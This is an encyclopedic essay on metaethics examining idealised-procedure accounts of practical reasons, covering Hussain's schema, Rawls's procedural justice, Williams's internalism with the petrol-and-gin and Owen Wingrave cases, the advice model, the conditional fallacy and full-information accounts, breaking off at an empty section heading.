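# Defining an agent's reasons by an ideal procedure, and what makes the procedure's answers correct

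## Reasons, ideal procedures and independent standards

In metaethics, idealised-procedure accounts hold that an agent's reasons consist in what the agent would want or judge after following a stated procedure under ideal conditions, such as having true beliefs, full information or coherent attitudes. Their defenders say that the procedure's result settles what the reasons are, rather than revealing reasons that were there anyway. It is then hard to say what could make one run of the procedure correct and another mistaken, since there is nothing outside the procedure to check the result against.

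### Normative reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is one for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister and a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for the minister to introduce it, and it may also move her to do so. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. His profits explain her action, but they do not count in favour of her introducing the tax as minister.

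Normative reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What the speaker ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. People can also be ignorant of the reasons they have. In an example of Judith Thomson's, a freak coincidence that no one could have foreseen means that flipping a light switch at home will cause a flash of lightning in the neighbour's house and burn the neighbour badly. Some philosophers conclude that such unforeseeable facts have no bearing on what a person ought to do. Others distinguish what she ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given the facts she knows, and on their view the burn does count against flipping the switch. If people can have reasons they don't know about, we cannot infer those reasons directly from what they now want or think,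 so some accounts appeal to what they would want or think under ideal conditions.

Philosophers disagree about whether "counting in favour" can be explained. T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, among others, take the idea of a reason to be primitive, meaning that it can't be explained in more basic terms. Idealised-procedure accounts are one attempt to explain it.

### The general form of the accounts

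The philosopher Nadeem Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012), gives a schema that fits a great many of them. Slightly reworded, it runs:

The fact that P is just the fact that outcome O would result if subject S followed procedure R in conditions C.

One of Hussain's examples is that the brownness of the grass can be a reason to water it. In the schema, let P be the claim that the brownness of the grass is a reason for a certain gardener to water it. S is the gardener. R is working out, from what she cares about, what to do about the lawn. C is her having true beliefs about the state of the grass and the effect and cost of watering it. O is her wanting to water the grass because it is brown. On this account, for her to have the reason just is for her to be someone who would end up with that desire. She has the reason even if she is abroad and believes the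 lawn is green, because the schema concerns what she would want, not what she wants now. If the grass is already dead, the procedure run on true beliefs does not produce the desire, so P is false. The outcome has to vary with whether P is true, or it could not determine whether she has the reason.

The schema makes a claim about what it is for anything to be a reason at all. This is stronger than claiming that a particular fact is a reason because of something else, for instance that the brown grass is a reason because the gardener wants it not to be brown. Hussain sets that kind of "because" aside, on the ground that every metaethical theory has room for it.

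Philosophers who tie an agent's reasons to what the agent would be motivated to do under ideal conditions disagree about what those conditions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several proposals. Michael Smith requires full information, or at least the absence of relevant false beliefs. Richard Brandt requires that the agent has completed "cognitive psychotherapy", a course of confronting one's desires with the facts. Stephen Darwall requires vivid awareness of everything relevant, and Bernard Williams requires faultless deliberation from the agent's existing motivations. Christine Korsgaard requires practical rationality, and John McDowell requires ideal virtue.

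Some ways of specifying the ideal agent or procedure leave the account empty. If "fully rational" means "moved by all the reasons one has", then a fully rational agent is moved by her reasons by definition, and nothing follows about what those reasons are. Critics have made this complaint about appeals to virtue, and it may also apply to some appeals to rationality. For a similar reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* excludes conditions that amount to "whatever it takes" to get the answer right. A procedure defined that way presupposes an independent standard, a fact about the right answer that holds whatever the procedure delivers.

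### The Euthyphro contrast

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises for procedures. Either the procedure gives an answer because the answer is right, or the answer is right because the procedure gives it. Philosophers call this difference the Euthyphro contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports Korsgaard's names for the two sides. Substantive realists think some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track moral truths that exist independently of those procedures. Procedural realists, including Korsgaard, think moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them.

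Something can be a perfectly reliable indicator of a fact without making it a fact. Blue litmus paper turns red in acid. Imagine a paper that turns red in every acid and in nothing else. A solution is then acidic if and only if the paper would turn red in it, but the paper doesn't make the solution acidic. If the paper stayed blue in vinegar, people would throw away the paper and still call vinegar an acid. A vote, by contrast, can make a law of cricket what it is. Hussain mentions the law that a batsman is not out when the ball touches the wicket, so long as the bail does not come completely off the top of the stumps. The Marylebone Cricket Club, which is responsible for the laws, made this so by a vote. Its members had no earlier fact about bails to discover, and if they had voted the other way, the law would be different.

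An "if and only if" claim holds for both the litmus paper and the vote, so it cannot express what defenders of idealised procedures mean. Hussain therefore requires that the procedure determine whether P, whereas the litmus paper only reflects an independent fact.

Constructivism puts truths about reasons on the cricket side of this contrast. It holds that they are determined by a procedure, or by what follows from an agent's standpoint, meaning the whole set of the agent's judgements about what is a reason for what. John Rawls brought the term into moral theory in lectures published in 1980, where he wrote of moral facts that there are "no such facts apart from the procedure of construction as a whole". Rawls was concerned with justice, but Korsgaard and Sharon Street proposed constructivist accounts of practical reasons in general.

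The definition has two halves, a procedure and a standpoint, because constructivists disagree about which matters. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* describes the procedural wording as standard and sets out Street's objection to it. Rawls asks which principles people would agree to if they did not know who they were. Street regards this imagined agreement as a device for working out what already follows from valuing freedom and equality, and she thinks the same of procedures generally. Southwood is satisfied with neither version and puts standards of correct reasoning at the centre instead. None of these wordings removes the difficulty about correctness, since someone still has to say what makes a step of the procedure, an inference from the standpoint or a piece of reasoning correct.

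People want to define an agent's reasons by an ideal procedure because this links the reasons to the agent's own concerns and requires no facts beyond the reach of natural science. Realists hold that some truths about reasons do not depend on any actual or imagined perspective. They object that a procedure starting from a person's attitudes might yield no reason against genocide for someone whose desires genocide would serve. They also object, as David Enoch has, that it is unclear why a theory that makes reasons depend on the agent's responses should correct those responses at all.

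### Cake, trial and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) offers a clear case in which a procedure makes its results right without any independent standard, and compares it with two cases of a different sort.

Several people have to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. They let one person cut, on condition that he takes the last piece. If there are four people and he cuts three pieces of 30 per cent and one of 10, the others will leave him the 10, so the best he can do is to make every piece 25 per cent. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. Everyone knows before the cutting starts what a fair division would be, and the method is sure to produce it if the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as he can get.

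A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. It is a case of imperfect procedural justice because no rules of evidence guarantee that result. A court can follow every rule, with nobody at fault, and still convict an innocent person.

Gambling has no independent standard for a fair outcome. Suppose two people start with 10 each and bet 2 on the toss of a fair coin, then 2 again. Each toss has an expected gain of zero: ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. The first player wins both tosses, so they finish with 14 and 6. Provided that both played willingly and neither cheated, that division is fair, as 10 and 10 or 6 and 14 would have been. Before the first toss each player's expected final holding was 10, but that describes the odds and is not a standard for judging the result. The fairness of the division depends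 on how it came about. If the winner had used a two-headed coin, the same division would have been unfair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, in which any outcome is right provided that the players properly followed a fair procedure.

The entry on this distinction in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, *Procedural justice* (2015), in effect sorts these cases by the Euthyphro contrast. With the cake and the trial, a procedure's standing depends on the justice of the outcomes it produces. In the pure case, which the entry illustrates with a lottery, an outcome is just because a just procedure produced it. Constructivists about reasons want something like the pure case, and Southwood quotes Enoch's description of their project as an attempt to generalise from it.

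### What makes an answer correct, and a departure an error

Any account that defines an agent's reasons by an ideal procedure must explain what makes the procedure's answers correct, and why a departure from them is an error rather than just a different answer.

For the cake and the trial, the independent standard determines both what makes an outcome correct and what makes it a mistake. The correct division of the cake is equal shares, and whether a conviction is correct depends on whether the defendant is guilty, however well the court behaved. Pure procedures also leave room for error, though of a narrower kind. Suppose the loser of the two bets miscounts and hands over 3 instead of the 4 he owes, so the players leave with 13 and 7. This division is wrong because *these* bets, on the terms both players accepted, came out at 14 and 6. Fair bets at other stakes could have ended at 13 and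 7, so that division isn't wrong in itself.

Street looks for comparable errors in judgements about reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells Street's example of a simple organism that values only its own survival and finds a plant it does not know is poisonous. Because the organism values survival and the plant is poisonous, it has a reason not to eat the plant. If it judges that it should eat, it is mistaken by its own standards. A second organism that values only its own death has a reason to eat the same plant. On Street's view, this organism is not mistaken to value death, because no standard outside its own judgements applies to it.

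The comparison with gambling fails in one respect, however. Rawls insists that a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only when people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of goods *could* have come about through fair bets, so if that were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. Theories of reasons cannot meet this condition, because hardly anyone ever has full information or deliberates faultlessly, so the schema has to define reasons by what *would* result. But if two people never gambled, there is no division that fair betting would have produced, because nothing settles how the coin would have landed. An imagined procedure can determine someone's reasons only if the subject, the steps and the conditions together determine a result.

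Greif describes a man, Joe, whose values seem not to settle what he should do. Joe values both his long-term health and smoking. If he starts from the value he places on health, he concludes that he should give up cigarettes, but if he starts from the value he places on smoking, he concludes that he need not live so long. Street replies that Joe should start from whichever he values more strongly, since the stronger value is more truly his.

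That reply needs its own defence, because she has added a rule to the procedure. Her general view is that the rules are constitutive norms, which one must largely follow to count as judging or valuing at all. This is somewhat plausible for means and ends. If a man insists that he must be home by midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and sees no reason at all to catch it, one may well doubt that he really judges that he must be home. The view is much less plausible for Joe. As Greif points out, a smoker who starts from his weaker value is still valuing something, even if he does it badly. So the rule about starting points seems to need some other support. If it is simply true that people ought to reason in that order, then there is a normative truth that no procedure produced. If a further procedure makes it true, the same question arises about that procedure, which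 starts the regress that Hussain investigates.

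## Petrol taken for gin: reasons as the outcome of sound deliberation

Bernard Williams bases his account of reasons on the procedure of thinking about what to do, starting from what one already cares about. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) distinguishes two readings of "A has a reason to φ", where φ stands for some action. On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if φ-ing would serve one of A's motives, while on the external reading it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams argues that external statements, when properly isolated, are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. Philosophers call his position internalism about reasons, and its denial externalism.

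In a later essay, Williams wrote that A has a reason to φ only if A could conclude that he should φ by a "sound deliberative route" from the motivations he already has. This is a necessary condition, which is weaker than the identity in Hussain's schema. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) points out that the condition fits two different views. The result of sound deliberation might merely indicate what A's reasons are, as litmus paper indicates acid, or it might make them his reasons. Sobel thinks Williams leans towards the second view, the only one that would make his account an idealised-procedure account.

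### The gin and the petrol

On the simplest internal account, A has a reason to φ if and only if φ-ing would satisfy some desire of A's, or A believes that it would. Williams calls this "sub-Humean", because people sometimes ascribe it to David Hume, whose own views were more complex. Williams thinks the account is too simple, and gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. Does the man have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

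Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. If the man drinks it, though, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain what he does, just as they would have if the belief had been true. Williams still declines to stipulate on that basis that the man has a reason, because he wants an account of reasons to bear on whether people are rational as well as on why they act.

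He concludes that a desire gives A no reason to φ if the desire depends on a false belief, or if A is wrong to think that φ-ing would help to satisfy it. Both descriptions fit the drinker. He wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin involves no mistake, but drinking from this bottle would not satisfy it. Like Street's organism with the poisonous plant, the drinker is mistaken by his own standards.

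A person can also have a reason without knowing it. If there is real gin in the cupboard and the man does not know it, he plausibly has a reason to open the cupboard. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to be fairly close and immediate. If a previous owner buried a case of gin under the garden, it is more natural to say that the man *would* have a reason to dig if he knew about it. Williams does not try to say how close the fact must be, except that this must have something to do with whether the man's ignorance helps to explain what he actually does.

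People may also be ignorant of their own motives. An unconscious desire gives someone a reason to φ only if φ-ing could be a sensible answer to the question of how to satisfy it. Some actions are related to an unconscious desire only symbolically, and the desire may then explain the action without giving the person a reason for it.

### What deliberation can change

Williams calls the starting point of deliberation the agent's subjective motivational set, or S. It contains desires, but also dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects. None of these has to be selfish. Deliberation can also add motives to S or remove them.

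Removing a false belief usually removes the motives that depended on it, as with the petrol, and adding a true belief can create new ones. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes someone who wants to spend the day at the beach and learns that the Number 5 bus is the most efficient way to get there. If she deliberates soundly, she will come to want to take the Number 5.

For Williams, someone who wants to go to the beach begins to reason practically when she concludes that she has a reason to take the bus because it is the most convenient, cheapest or most pleasant way to get there. Merely discovering that a bus goes there is not practical reasoning. Her conclusion depends on her other motives, so if she hates crowds and has the whole day free, she might conclude that she has a reason to take a long walk instead.

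Deliberation can also do more than find means to an end. A person who wants to swim and to have a long lunch can see that she can do both if she swims first. If two of her aims can't be reconciled, she can consider which matters more to her, and Williams insists that she can do this without measuring both on a common scale. She can also work out what would count as getting what she wants. If she wants an entertaining evening, she has to decide what that would be, and a concert would be the entertainment itself rather than a means to it.

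Imagination stretches deliberation further than any other operation. Someone may favour a change only because he has never properly pictured life after it. A man who longs to live on a remote farm might picture a wet February there, with the nearest neighbour an hour away, and no longer want to go. Imagination can also create desires, and other people can prompt it by persuasion. Williams thinks this matters as much for politics as for private decisions.

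None of these operations has to end in a single best action, and Williams gives no rules for their order or for when they are complete. He says there is an "essential indeterminacy" in what counts as rational deliberation, and that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. "A has a reason to φ" is therefore vague, since one may take a more or less ambitious view of the deliberation that would lead A to φ. He regards this vagueness as a merit because he thinks practical reasoning is itself indeterminate.

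The vagueness is a more serious problem for Williams than he allows, because an imagined procedure whose steps are partly open may not determine a result. Suppose a banker with no interest in nursing reads a novel about a hospital and then wants to be a nurse. If the change counts as deliberation, he had a reason to become a nurse before he opened the book, but if it counts as conversion, he had none. On Williams's account, there may be no fact about whether it was deliberation or conversion. Some cases like this are tolerable, but if conversion counted as deliberation in general, almost anyone might have a reason to do almost anything, and internalism would exclude very little.

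### Owen Wingrave

Williams needs internalism to exclude some claims about reasons that people make with great confidence. One of his examples is a person who needs medicine but has no interest in staying healthy. If this indifference does not come from a false belief, and no deliberation from the person's other motives would overcome it, Williams thinks the person has no reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that these are strong assumptions and that we can seldom know they hold. People who tell such a person that he has a reason may well think that at some level he must want to be well, in which case they are making an internal claim.

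The claim in Williams's main example doesn't rest on any such thought. The example comes from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten turned into an opera. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join. They would not take this back if they learned that nothing in Owen's S would lead him to the army by deliberation, so they must mean it externally.

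Williams then asks what external reason statements could mean. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would help to explain the action. But if the family's statement was ever true, it was true while Owen had no inclination to join, so its truth alone could never explain his joining. Owen might join because he comes to *believe* that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to do so. But once he believes that, he has the relevant motive, and an internal statement would be true of him. To find out what is special about the external claim, one has to look at how he could come to believe it.

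The family might persuade Owen with a moving speech, but an externalist requires him to come to believe he has a reason to join because he is considering the matter in the right way. Williams can only understand that as deliberating correctly. The external statement therefore amounts roughly to the claim that, if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to join, whatever his original motives. But he has no motive from which to deliberate towards that conclusion. If he did, the family's claim would already have been true on the internal reading.

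Williams considers the reply that any rational agent has a general disposition to do what he believes there is reason for him to do. Owen could then acquire the belief, and the disposition would supply the motive. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because nobody has yet said what Owen would believe. He allows the family many other criticisms, since it may be sensible to call someone cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent. But if they also suggest that he is irrational, after giving up any claim about his own motives, Williams calls it "bluff".

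Sobel argues that the premise about explanation can't support this conclusion. Williams says that a reason must be something a person could act on. If "could" covers every possible situation, the premise excludes hardly anything. Someone with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery, and would then count them for that reason. If "could" means "could after sound deliberation from his existing motives", the premise is the same claim as internalism and cannot be an argument for it. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, reads Williams as starting instead from an analysis of the concept of a reason. To believe that something is a reason for you is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. This reading avoids Sobel's dilemma, though externalists can reject the analysis.

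### Errors of fact and failures to care

Why should deliberation correct the drinker's belief about the bottle, but leave Owen's indifference to military honour as it is? *Internal Reasons and the Boy* (2019) calls the internalist's way of assessing people a "hybrid" because it combines the person's own goals with the actual facts. Someone could equally well propose combining the person's own beliefs with better goals.

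Williams answered this in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, the later essay that contains his formula. He wrote that every rational deliberator has in his S a general interest in being correctly informed and reasoning correctly. Telling the drinker what is in the bottle therefore serves something he already cares about. There is no such general interest in prudence or morality, so nobody may add those to S from outside.

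Sobel has two objections to this. The first is that Williams gives no argument that every rational agent has an interest in being well informed, though he demands an argument from anyone who says the same about morality. The second, which seems more damaging, is that even if everyone does want to be well informed, on Williams's view this only gives everyone a reason to *become* well informed. It does not follow that being well informed is part of what makes deliberation sound. Similarly, if all rational people preferred looking at great paintings to looking at cheap imitations, that would not make looking at great paintings part of sound deliberation.

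In the drinker's case, Williams doesn't need to assume a general interest in the truth. Only gin will satisfy the man's desire for gin, so that desire is enough to make petrol the wrong thing for him to drink. But this covers only beliefs about how to satisfy a desire he already has. It doesn't explain why the farm-lover's desire should count for less once he has imagined February on the farm.

Connie Rosati, writing about what is good for a person rather than about reasons, has proposed a more careful way of tying the corrections to the agent's concerns. Her "two-tier" view allows an ideal condition to count only if the person, reflecting in the best conditions she can normally attain, would care about what she would want in that ideal condition. Sobel thinks this is better than Williams's account, but he would prefer a defence of correcting the agent's factual beliefs that does not depend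 on her motives. He believes such a defence exists but does not give it.

### Korsgaard and McDowell

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, objects to the way Williams uses facts about motivation. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she separates two doubts about pure practical reason, by which Kantians mean reason that guides action without relying on desires. One is about content (whether it tells people to do anything in particular), and the other is about motivation (whether it could move anyone to act). She argues that every argument for the doubt about motivation presupposes the doubt about content.

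Korsgaard agrees with Williams that a reason must be capable of motivating a rational person. Suppose that reason includes a principle against treating other people merely as tools. Rational people would be moved by it, since being moved by principles of reason is part of being rational, and anyone it did not move would to that extent be irrational. Williams says that Owen has no motive from which to reach the conclusion that he has a reason to join the army. This shows that he has no such reason only if all rational deliberation works on motives that one already has, which a Kantian denies. Korsgaard need not agree with Owen's family that he should enlist. She argues that one has to find out what principles practical reason contains before saying what it can motivate people to do.

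Williams replied in the later essay that he could not rule this out in advance. Someone who claims that every rational deliberator is committed to the constraints of morality has to argue for it, and "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". This is fair, but given his concession, Williams can no longer use the case of Owen to show that there are no external reasons, because what the case shows depends on a theory of sound deliberation that neither side has established. Williams also still has arguments to supply, as Sobel's complaint about the general interest in truth makes clear.

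In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), John McDowell attacks a different part of the reasoning. He accepts that Owen would have to come to see the matter correctly, but denies that Owen would have to do so by deliberating. People often come to appreciate things in other ways. Someone who hears only noise in a kind of music might, after years of living with a musician, hear what is good about it, though no argument from his earlier tastes would have brought him to this. In the same way, a conversion or a better upbringing might bring a person to see a reason that was already there.

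Sobel finds this position unattractive because he thinks it must connect good reasons with *bad* deliberation. That seems unfair to McDowell, since a change that involves no deliberation is not bad deliberation. But the brain surgery is a difficulty for him. Surgery could give a person a new interest as easily as conversion could, so McDowell has to explain why only the convert has learned something. The natural answer is that the convert now sees correctly and the patient does not, but this relies on an independent standard, so anyone who gives it is no longer defining reasons by a procedure.

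Williams's own reply, which Tubert quotes, concerns the ideal person whom such a view uses to determine what is correct. Suppose that someone has reason to do exactly what the *phronimos*, Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, would have reason to do in the same circumstances. The phronimos is temperate and does not even need self-control. An ordinary person who knows that he lacks temperance has good reason to avoid things that a temperate person could safely do. A man who never stops at one drink may have a reason to stay away from a party where the phronimos would enjoy a glass and go home. Including the man's intemperance among the circumstances does not help, because the phronimos, being temperate, could not be in those circumstances.

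### The squash player and the traveller

Williams's point about temperance applies to any account that derives people's reasons from better versions of themselves. Michael Smith illustrates this with the example of a squash player, adapted from Gary Watson. She has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting him.

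On the example model, which Tubert calls the exemplar model, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would want to do in their place. The player then has a reason to walk over, even though someone in such a rage is likely to lash out. On Smith's advice model, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would want their actual selves to do. The ideal player knows about the rage and would want the actual player to leave the court and calm down, which is obviously the better verdict.

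Philosophers usually write A for the actual person and A+ for the ideal one. The two models differ in whose action A+'s desire is about:

| | What A+ wants | What the squash player has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | that A+ should φ | walk over and shake hands |
| Advice model | that A should φ, given what A is like | leave the court and calm down |

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), had already used an adviser of this kind to explain what is good for a person. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and wants a tall glass of milk, which would remind him of home. He does not know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon make him better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body, circumstances and tastes, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were about to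 take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would want to drink clear fluids.

Like the man with the petrol, Lonnie wants the wrong thing because he doesn't know a fact. But Railton also wants Lonnie-Plus to choose for Lonnie rather than for himself, and a case about wine, which Sobel takes from James Griffin, shows why. A fully informed person would presumably have a refined palate and might want expensive wines that taste the same as cheap ones to everyone else. It would be silly to tell someone who can't taste the difference that the expensive bottle is much better for him, and a good adviser would tell him to buy the cheap one.

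According to Sobel, Railton held that the informed desire merely "tracks" a person's good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and what would relieve it, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for him because he knows this. This puts Lonnie-Plus on the litmus side of the Euthyphro contrast. Sobel puts Smith there too, because Smith expects fully rational people to agree and explains their agreement by moral truths they would all recognise. This is surprising, as Smith also writes that facts about desirability "are constituted by" facts about what people would want if fully rational. If Sobel is right, neither of the best-known versions of the advice model shows how an adviser's wanting something could make it a reason.

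The account also has to specify which parts of A's psychology the adviser should accept and which the adviser should correct. A craving for pickles may give Irina a reason to eat some, so her adviser must consider it, but the drinker's adviser should ignore the drinker's desire to drink from this bottle. Tubert proposes distinguishing these desires by whether they depend on other desires through reasoning. The drinker wants this bottle because he wants gin, so his adviser can criticise the desire by showing that the reasoning fails. Irina's craving depends on no other desire, so her adviser treats it as part of her circumstances.

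Tubert's test handles Irina's craving for pickles well, but the squash player's rage is harder to accommodate. Her urge to hit her opponent need not depend on any other desire, so her adviser has to treat it as a fixed circumstance, like Irina's craving. Yet a good adviser would help Irina satisfy her craving and help the player avoid acting on her urge. Tubert might say that the player has a small reason to hit him, which her other motives outweigh. Otherwise the adviser must distinguish desires that deserve to be satisfied from those that are only obstacles, which Tubert's test does not do.

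### The conditional fallacy

The example model commits the conditional fallacy, which was named before anyone applied it to the squash player. As Shope (1978) describes in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, philosophers make this mistake when they explain a statement in terms of what would happen if some event occurred, but forget that the event may change whether the statement is true.

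In one version of the mistake, the imagined event would help make a false statement true. For example, if we define having an opinion about a new bridge as being disposed to state one if a pollster asked, we may wrongly count a woman who has never thought about the bridge as already having an opinion, because she might form one on the spot. The imagined event can also destroy what it is supposed to reveal. It would be a mistake to define a dark cellar as one that would look dark to someone who switched on the light.

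Definitions of reasons by what an ideal agent would want are open to the same objection. Robert Johnson pressed it against accounts of internal reasons in a 1999 article. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that A has a reason to φ if and only if A would want to φ if A were ideal.
2. Take a case in which A has a reason to φ *because* A is not ideal. A hiker who does not know which mushrooms are poisonous has a reason to look them up.
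3. Imagine the hiker as ideal. She now has full information, so she already knows which mushrooms are poisonous.
4. The ideal hiker therefore has no use for the book and no desire to consult it.
5. By the supposition in step 1, the actual hiker has no reason to consult the book either, which is absurd.

The hiker's reason depended on her ignorance, but the test for that reason supposed that she was not ignorant. The same kind of test can eliminate reasons to become more rational, seek advice or avoid temptation. It eliminates the squash player's reason to leave the court, and also appears to give her a reason to shake hands that she does not really have.

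The advice model repairs this by leaving the actual person as she is. The ideal hiker doesn't need the book herself, but she can want the actual hiker to look things up. Tubert thinks Williams mostly wrote as if he held the example model, although his remarks about temperance show that he recognised the problem. She defends the advice model as a better statement of his view.

### What the advice model costs

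The advice model ties reasons to motivation much more loosely than Williams did. Johnson objected, in an earlier article that Tubert quotes, that the adviser's desire is not a motivation. If I want you to leave the court, my desire does not move me to leave it, and it may not move you either. So on this model a person can have a reason that nobody, ideal or actual, wants to act on. Johnson concluded that the model connects reasons with advice and should not count as internalism.

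Sobel draws the opposite lesson from the same gap. He accepts the advice model and concludes that internalism is false. He calls a reason fragile if becoming an ideal deliberator would destroy it. The squash player's reason to leave the court is fragile because her ideal self has no rage to control. Since no sound deliberator would conclude that she herself should leave, Williams's formula makes the player's reason external. Sobel still holds that people have the reasons they do because of their motives. He gives up only the claim that a reason must be able to move the person after sound deliberation.

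Fragile reasons may be less of a problem for internalism than this suggests. The squash player might notice her hand tightening on the racquet and leave for the right reason, although she is far from ideal. In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson Ishii (2003) argues that such reasons do not threaten internalism at all. Part of the dispute is about what internalism is. She defines it as the view that people have a reason to act only if acting would serve one of their motives, and leaving the court surely serves the player's motives. Sobel accepts that Williams once put it that way but takes the formula about sound deliberation to be Williams's official version.

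Sobel also describes "superfragile" reasons, which nobody could both have and be moved by at the same time. His possible example is a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once but do not want again. Those who have tried it would recommend it but have no reason to try it again, while those who have not cannot appreciate what there is to recommend. Tubert doubts that this is a real case, because a trusted friend could tell someone what the taste is like and convince him that it is worth trying.

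Mark Schroeder's example of a surprise party is harder to deal with. A man loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him in the next room. That fact seems to be a reason for him to go in, but if a trusted friend told him about the party, the surprise would be gone and so would the reason. Robertson, a philosopher at Cardiff, calls such objections "finkish" and defends the thesis that people must be able to act for their reasons. If the thesis is true, it may well be good for the man to go in, but the party is not a reason for him to do so.

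Tubert tries to restore the link with motivation by requiring the adviser to hold fixed what A is able to do, including which considerations A can recognise and respond to. Then, if something is a reason for A to φ, there is a possible situation in which it moves A to φ while A's basic desires and abilities stay the same. She defends this requirement by pointing out that nobody would advise a friend to get to work on time by opening her wings and flying. Williams, too, says that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice.

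She uses this against Smith and his co-author Philip Pettit, who had tried to fit external reasons into the advice model. They proposed that an external reason is one that A's fully rational self would want A to act on, although A cannot recognise and respond to it. Tubert replies that if the squash player's adviser must allow for her inability to control her temper, the adviser must also allow for her other inabilities, and so will never recommend something on grounds that she could not respond to.

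The argument is effective against Pettit and Smith, but the restriction has the unwelcome consequence that the player has no reason to shake her opponent's hand if she cannot stay calm near him. Many people would say instead that she has a reason but is in no state to act on it. On Tubert's version, people can also lose reasons just by becoming worse at responding to them.

Another way to reconnect advice with motivation is to ask what A would be moved to do after meeting A+ in person, but this brings back the conditional fallacy. Hyun, in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes a Mrs. Prideful, who would lose all her ordinary motivations, even the desire to eat when hungry, if she realised she was dealing with someone far more rational than herself. If her reasons depended on what would move her after the meeting, she would have no reason to eat now.

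Eric Wiland, in *Good advice and rational action* (2000), objects that real people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and that they take advice only from other people. He thinks an account that took advice seriously would move towards externalism. He has also pointed out that advisers do not always recommend what they want people to do. A therapist might tell a couple to abstain from sex because she expects them to disobey and have more of it. Tubert replies that the therapist is treating the couple rather than advising them, and that only sincere advice, addressed to a person's capacity to reason, is relevant.

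Rosati worries that a fully rational or fully informed adviser might differ so much from the actual person that the advice would, in effect, come from a stranger. Tubert accepts this, so her adviser only has to reason without mistakes and have the information relevant to the choice at hand. This requires little when the choice is which bus to take, but when the choice is between careers or between countries to live in, the relevant information includes what each life would be like.

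## Comparing possible lives: whether full information yields one answer

Full-information accounts set the most demanding ideal condition. They hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew, completely and vividly, everything about the lives open to her. Someone choosing between two careers, for example, would know what it would be like to live through each. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people fully acquainted with two options which they prefer. Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Railton developed versions of it. They mostly wrote about a person's good, but their accounts run into the same difficulties when extended to reasons.

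### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a person tests a desire she already has by repeatedly picturing the facts that bear on it, as vividly as she can, at moments when they could affect it. Nobody praises her, threatens her or tells her what she ought to want, because Brandt wants only the facts to influence the desire. Suppose a man avoids dogs because one bit him when he was a boy. Whenever a dog comes near, he pictures how few dogs bite. Brandt calls his aversion irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive, however odd other people find it.

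Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt asks only for established facts, whereas Railton asks for full information. Brandt's limit makes his procedure easier to imagine, but it also means that a miner's desire to work in dust that destroys the lungs could pass the test if no scientist has yet discovered the harm.

Railton's adviser, Lonnie-Plus, has no such limit and also makes no errors of reasoning. When Lonnie is thirsty, Lonnie-Plus needs to know only a little physiology to advise him. If Lonnie were choosing between careers, Lonnie-Plus would need to know what years in each would be like for him.

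The adviser also needs a way to get from what he wants for himself to what he wants for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual counterpart. We would conclude that the adviser was perverse, not that hard work was good for his counterpart. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for him, and the account was supposed to explain what is good for him.

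### Reporting lives and living them

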